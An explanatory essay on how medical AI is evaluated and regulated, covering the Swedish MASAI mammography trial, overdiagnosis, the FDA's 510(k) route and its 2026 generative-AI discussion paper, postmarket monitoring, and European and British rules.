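Screening programmes are better suited to very large trials because they already invite many people and record what they find. In the Swedish MASAI trial, investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, an AI program called Transpara sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

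*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the final result, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening didn't find but that were diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

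| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no clear increase in false alarms. For a country short of radiologists, the reduced workload would be a success even if women's health stayed the same.

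The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but this reduction is uncertain because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. An outside radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called the reduction a clinically relevant improvement. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening was "non-inferior", which here meant no more than 20% worse, and it only just met that standard.

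The same radiologist pointed out that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with fairly experienced radiologists. The benefit of AI may also be larger or smaller where only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

### Why finding more cancers is not enough

Overdiagnosis means finding a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. It differs from a false alarm because the biopsy correctly shows cancer. Some tumours grow so slowly that a woman would have died of something else first. Doctors can't tell which ones, so they treat nearly all tumours, and some women have surgery or radiotherapy they didn't need.

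Overdiagnosis makes a screening programme look better. Suppose a programme finds breast cancer in 80 women, and 20 of them die of it within ten years, so 75% survive it. A more sensitive programme finds the same 80 cancers, plus harmless ones in 20 other women. Twenty women still die, but 80% of those diagnosed survive. The detection and survival rates are both higher, although nobody lives longer and 20 more women have had cancer treatment.

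It can also raise the measured sensitivity. In MASAI, sensitivity was the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. There were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If AI had found its 76 extra cancers but prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 74% to 78%. Most of the reported gain therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, not from fewer cancers appearing later.

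By the end of the follow-up, doctors had diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI group had many more cancers to begin with, although chance may explain part of the gap. The rest of the roughly 65 extra cancers were either cancers that women in the control group also had but that were not yet diagnosed, or cancers that would never have caused harm.

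The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small and not yet in the lymph nodes, when treatment works best. The other 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and many in situ cancers never do. But 12 of the 23 were the highest grade, which is more likely to become dangerous, and there was no increase in the lowest grade. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers, 38 compared with 48.

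Existing breast screening may cause little overdiagnosis. *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* (Allegretto) reports a UK study which estimated that 3.7% of cancers found by screening were overdiagnosed. But that is an average for cancers found without AI, and the rate may be higher among the extra cancers AI finds, since these include faint and early changes that two radiologists would have missed.

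Longer follow-up could help show whether the extra cancers were overdiagnosed. If AI mostly finds dangerous cancers sooner, the control group's total should catch up in later rounds, and the AI group should eventually have fewer advanced cancers and deaths. But if women in the control group also move to AI-supported screening, it will find their harmless cancers too, and the totals would become similar even if many of the extra cancers had been overdiagnosed. Comparing deaths would avoid this problem, but a trial would need many years and probably far more women to do so.

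AI may not increase cancer detection everywhere either. A study at Johns Hopkins, which Allegretto also covers, found no significant change in cancer detection or recalls when radiologists who read mammograms without a second reader began using an AI tool.

### How rarely anyone measures health

In April 2026, Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg asked in *Nature Medicine* whether AI is improving healthcare. According to *Is AI in Hospitals Really Helping Patients?* (Isenegger, 2026), they answered that in many cases we don't know. Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint* reports their argument that most studies measure a program's accuracy on old or highly controlled data, and that research funding may reward novelty and high scores more than careful tests of clinical impact.

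A count published in August 2026 supports them. HealthDay reports that Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials of the 1,357 AI devices that the US regulator had cleared by December 2025. They could link only 2.5% of the devices to a registered prospective trial, and found three studies that measured outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Not every device needs such a study. For software that only makes a scan faster, for example, it could be enough to show that the images are just as good. But these exceptions can't explain why the researchers found only three studies.

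The evidence for LLMs is also thin. Marcus's *Have LLMs improved patient outcomes?* quotes a review in which Eric Topol, who is generally optimistic about medical AI, concluded that there is "very little evidence" of LLMs improving health outcomes.

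## What must a system show before it may be used?

In the United States, a company can usually sell a medical AI device without showing that it improves patients' health. Most of these devices reach the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The company must also show that its device is as safe and effective as the earlier one.

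The evidence for an AI system that reads medical images is often a test on stored scans. Medical Device Network (2025) reports that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly with retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks. The FDA has noted that these tests give a baseline but aren't designed to predict how a device will behave in real use.

Comparing each device with an earlier one can also let standards slip. No test can prove that two programs are exactly equal, so the comparison has to allow some margin. Suppose the first program finds 90% of fractures, and each successor may be up to 2 points worse than the program before it. The fifth successor could find only 80%, even though every comparison was acceptable.

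A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take another route, De Novo, and the riskiest devices need full approval, usually with clinical studies. But using an LLM doesn't automatically make a device new or high-risk. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA cleared UpDoc through 510(k) in December 2025. UpDoc uses an LLM for conversation, but it follows a fixed protocol and a clinician supervises it. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The two reports are consistent only if UpDoc is not yet on sale.

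### Advice that needs no clearance

Some software is exempt from these requirements because US law doesn't count it as a device. The exemption covers certain programs that advise health professionals, provided they don't analyse medical images or signals and the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support keeps this distinction, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains.

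A program that suggests cephalexin for a pregnant woman's urinary infection could qualify for the exemption if it shows her doctor the culture result and the guideline it used. A program that finds pneumonia on an X-ray could not qualify, even if it explains its findings well. A chatbot that gives the antibiotic advice directly to the woman could not qualify either, because the exemption applies only to advice for professionals.

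The exemption assumes that the doctor will catch bad advice. This is reasonable for a simple formula, but an LLM's written reasons may not show what produced its answer, and a busy doctor may not check them. Since exempt software needs no clearance, its maker doesn't have to show the FDA how often the advice is wrong.

### A grid for judging risk

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions about devices that use generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text or images. The agency describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether existing law would allow the approaches it discusses. Lawyers and consultants disagree about whether it would. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the ideas for testing before release fit existing procedures,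 while those for monitoring afterwards may need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) predicts that Congress would almost certainly have to change the law.

Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the FDA is considering a new approach because it thinks the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual kind of testing. A program that reads electrocardiograms takes one kind of input and gives one of a few outputs, so its maker can test a representative sample, but a chatbot accepts anything a person types.

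The paper places each function of a device on a grid. One axis is how independently the function acts. It may only inform, as a heart-risk score does, or direct the user towards an action, or act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. The other axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics gives several of the FDA's examples:

| | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
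|---|---|---|
| Directs the user | Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Advises whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

The FDA would judge a function by what it does, so a clear instruction wouldn't count as mere information just because it came with "talk to your doctor." The risk may also be higher when the user is a patient, because patients are less able than doctors to spot a mistake. For advice on when to seek care, the agency would count both unnecessary referrals and missed emergencies as errors, so a chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department wouldn't be considered safe.

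The grid leaves out how many people use a device. If a chatbot seriously harms one in 100,000 of its 10 million users, it harms 100 people. A program that prescribes on its own and harms one in 1,000 of its 10,000 patients harms ten, yet it would probably rank higher on the grid. Regulators still have good reason to care about the risk to each patient.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper also doesn't settle which software counts as a device, how the grid relates to the agency's three existing risk classes, or how much evidence a device would need at each point on the grid.

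### An examination, then practice

The FDA's main idea is to assess a device's competence somewhat as medicine assesses a doctor's. Doctors pass examinations and then practise under supervision, without being tested on every situation they might face. Similarly, a device would first be benchmarked and then undergo "clinical confirmation", a check that it works in real or realistic use.

The benchmarks would cover safety, clinical skill and reliability across different conditions, with extra tests for systems that carry out tasks by themselves. One of the ten elements Innolitics lists is recognising an emergency as a conversation develops. A tester might play a mother who asks about feeding her five-week-old son, mentions a fever only in her third message and insists that he seems fine. The device would have to detect the fever, advise urgent care and maintain that advice if she objects. Other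 elements include calculating doses for patients with weak kidneys, indicating uncertainty, resisting attempts to draw the device outside its purpose, and giving consistent answers when a question is reworded.

The company would test the finished product, including its instructions, search tools and safeguards, and not just the underlying model. This is sensible because these additions can make a large difference, as they seem to have done for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians.

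The FDA also recognises that models may have already seen public test questions. It wants the people who grade answers to be independent of the company and the model's developer, and would apply the same rule to an LLM judge. But an independent LLM judge could still miss most factual errors, as GPT-4.1 did in OpenAI's own data.

For clinical confirmation, the FDA describes five approaches, which Innolitics presents in order of increasing rigour. Each leaves something unknown:

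| Approach | What investigators do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Run the device on real patients' past data | How people would respond to its output |
| Shadow deployment | Run it silently on current cases | Whether anyone would follow its advice |
| Standardised patients | Have trained actors consult it | How people who are really ill would use it |
| Clinician adjudication | Have clinicians judge its output on real cases | Whether those clinicians are right |
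| Prospective study | Follow new patients, sometimes in a randomised trial | Rare harms, unless the study is very large |

The order is debatable. A retrospective test against biopsies is stronger evidence of diagnostic accuracy than a panel's opinion of current cases. A silent test is also a poor fit for a public chatbot. Bean and colleagues found that people often leave out important symptoms, and a silent test can't reveal this problem.

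The FDA says that a prospective study might not be necessary in every case. It doesn't say which devices would need one.

### Good enough compared with whom?

According to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the FDA suggests asking whether a device does "as well as, or better than, a reference clinician". The reference could be a median clinician or a panel whose consensus reflects accepted care. A device that only matches the median is worse than about half of all clinicians. A panel's consensus is usually a higher standard, but it has the weaknesses of any expert answer key.

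The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the agency also asks whether a device should sometimes be compared with the care a patient would otherwise get, which might be a delayed appointment with a specialist or no care at all. This comparison is right for a village without a doctor. But a device that is better than no care could be worse than the doctors in a city, so approval on this basis would make sense only if the company had to limit sales to places like the village.

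Even with an agreed comparator, a requirement that a device perform "as well as" it must include a margin, which is how much worse the device may be and still pass. The margin largely determines the size of the study. Suppose doctors and the device both make serious errors with 3% of patients. To have an 80% chance of showing that the device's error rate is no more than 2 percentage points higher, a trial needs about 1,100 patients in each group. With a margin of 1 point, it needs about 4,600 in each group. The FDA asks for advice on sample sizes but doesn't propose a margin.

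Lenz sees a gap at an earlier stage, because the paper doesn't discuss how to write design requirements for a device whose answers vary. Companies normally derive their pass marks from those requirements.

### Do human credentials suit software?

An exam tests only a small part of what a doctor needs to know, but it works partly because people who are good at one medical task tend to be good at related ones. A doctor who can choose the right antibiotic in an exam can almost certainly also find a patient's allergies in the record. An LLM that chooses the right antibiotic may not be able to find the allergies, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's very different results on MedQA and PhysicianBench suggest. A good result on one task is therefore weaker evidence of ability on another for an LLM than for a person.

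A second opinion is also less likely to catch a mistake when both doctors follow the same model. Suppose 1,000 doctors each mishandle 1% of their patients, but for different reasons. A mishandled patient who asks for a second opinion will probably get a better answer. If all 1,000 doctors instead follow one model that mishandles 1% of patients, the second doctor is likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

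A tester can give software 30,000 cases, or the same case in a hundred different wordings, which no doctor would agree to. The comparison with doctors is useful for the order of the steps, from examination to supervised work to regular retesting, but it would be a mistake to copy the number of questions.

Patel and Blumenthal, whose work the FDA cites, want to oversee clinical AI as a "novel form of intelligence" instead of a traditional device. They support drawing on physician certification but say it would not be a "literal blueprint", according to RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI*.

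The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to broad claims of "competency" and asks for tests of the specific tasks a device will perform. This seems right, given how unevenly LLMs perform. The Chamber and the FDA may disagree little in practice, because the FDA would also choose its benchmarks based on each device's intended use.

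### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after it

The paper's most important question may be whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if its maker monitors it more closely after release. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices cleared, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before release tests only one version of the device in one group of patients, can bankrupt a small company, and can't reveal failures that nobody predicted.

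Wilson Sonsini describes three kinds of monitoring in the paper. The company could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after every important change, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, or watch for signs that performance is getting worse. None of these directly measures whether patients get better.

Monitoring also finds errors only after patients have been exposed to them. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations a week and makes a serious error in one of every 1,000. Clinicians review 200 random conversations each week. Each weekly sample has an 18% chance of including an error, so finding the first one takes five to six weeks on average. By then the chatbot has made about 55 serious errors. Reviewing the riskiest conversations first would help, but only if the company knows which ones they are.

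Relying on monitoring to make up for less certainty at the start also requires somebody to act on what the monitoring finds. Many healthcare organisations still had the first Epic Sepsis Model four years after the Michigan study exposed its weaknesses. Less certainty at the start may be acceptable for a device that drafts text for a doctor to correct, but a few weeks of undetected errors could kill patients if the device starts stroke treatment on its own.

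Lenz notes that the FDA offered a similar trade in its guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to make it.

### What the comments ask for

By the October deadline, the FDA had received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses including device makers and AI developers, supports the two axes but wants objective rules and worked examples for placing a device on them. It fears that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design products around the categories instead of the risks. It also opposes treating a tool as riskier just because patients use it. It argues that a program that prepares questions for a patient's next appointment is much less dangerous than one that tells her to change her medicine today.

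Groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. They argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

This conflicts with part of the Chamber's position. The Chamber wants the FDA to take account of any qualified person who reviews a device's output before it affects care. If a doctor's review lowers the device's official risk, the maker may need less evidence, and the doctor has to catch more of the errors. Given what experiments have found about automation bias, a company should have to show that the review works before the FDA takes it into account.

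The AMA called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Its framework for AI agents, published in October, is more specific. Its central principle, quoted by Kallur in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, is that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The nonbinding framework would divide responsibility according to how much each party controls the system, knows about its risks and can prevent harm.

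### Europe, Britain and the reporting checklists

In the European Union, most diagnostic software needs a certificate from an independent body designated by a national government. The manufacturer must supply a clinical evaluation showing that the product achieves its stated purpose and that its benefits outweigh its risks. A certified product doesn't necessarily make doctors more accurate. Prof. Valmed was certified, but in the ALLIANCE trial it saved time without improving diagnoses.

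The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Lawmakers have postponed these duties. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the duties will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The United Kingdom has relied more on adapting its existing device rules. Through a programme called the AI Airlock, its regulator works with companies to determine what evidence it should require for new kinds of AI. A separate body, NICE, advises the health service on what to use. In 2025, NICE recommended four programs that look for fractures on X-rays, on condition that hospitals collect more evidence while using them. The FDA is considering a similar trade, but for what companies may sell rather than what a health service uses.

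Researchers also have checklists for reporting studies of medical AI. TRIPOD+AI covers prediction models, DECIDE-AI covers small early studies in clinics, and CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials. Investigators who follow CONSORT-AI state which version of the system they tested, how they handled poor-quality inputs and what errors they found. These details help readers judge a study, but the checklists don't set a level of performance that a system must reach. A trial can satisfy every item even if it compares the system with a very weak alternative or finds the system useless.

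### Approving a system that keeps changing

Enrolment, analysis and peer review take time, so newer models have often replaced the one studied before the results appear, as happened with o1-preview. Regulators could hardly ever approve a current version if they required a completed trial of each one, but accepting every update without tests would mean relying on evidence about a different product.

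The FDA's main way of handling planned changes to a device is the predetermined change control plan. A company describes in advance which changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without a new application. Covington traces the first such plans to 2020, before Congress had formally authorised them.

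Under the discussion paper's approach, the company could repeat the device's original benchmarks after each change. Comparing each version with the original result, rather than with the previous version, would prevent the gradual decline in performance that 510(k) comparisons allow.

Reusing the same test also lets a company keep trying until an update passes by luck. Suppose an update that is no better than the current version has a 5% chance of appearing clearly better on the test. If the company tries 20 of these updates, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Using fresh cases for each test would reduce this risk. The FDA asks whether independent organisations could keep test cases secret and run some of the tests. Keeping the cases secret would also stop companies from training on them.

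Many products depend on a model that another company runs and may update or withdraw. The device's maker can ask for a fixed version and advance notice in its contract, or rerun a set of test cases every night to detect changes, as Innolitics has proposed. A nightly test would reveal a large change quickly, but it could miss one that affects only types of patients who are rare in the test set.

The FDA is also considering voluntary, confidential files in which model developers would describe their training data and known failures and promise to announce updates. Device makers could refer to a file without seeing its contents. The agency acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. A hospital that depends on such a product may therefore learn that the model has changed only when the product's answers start to differ.
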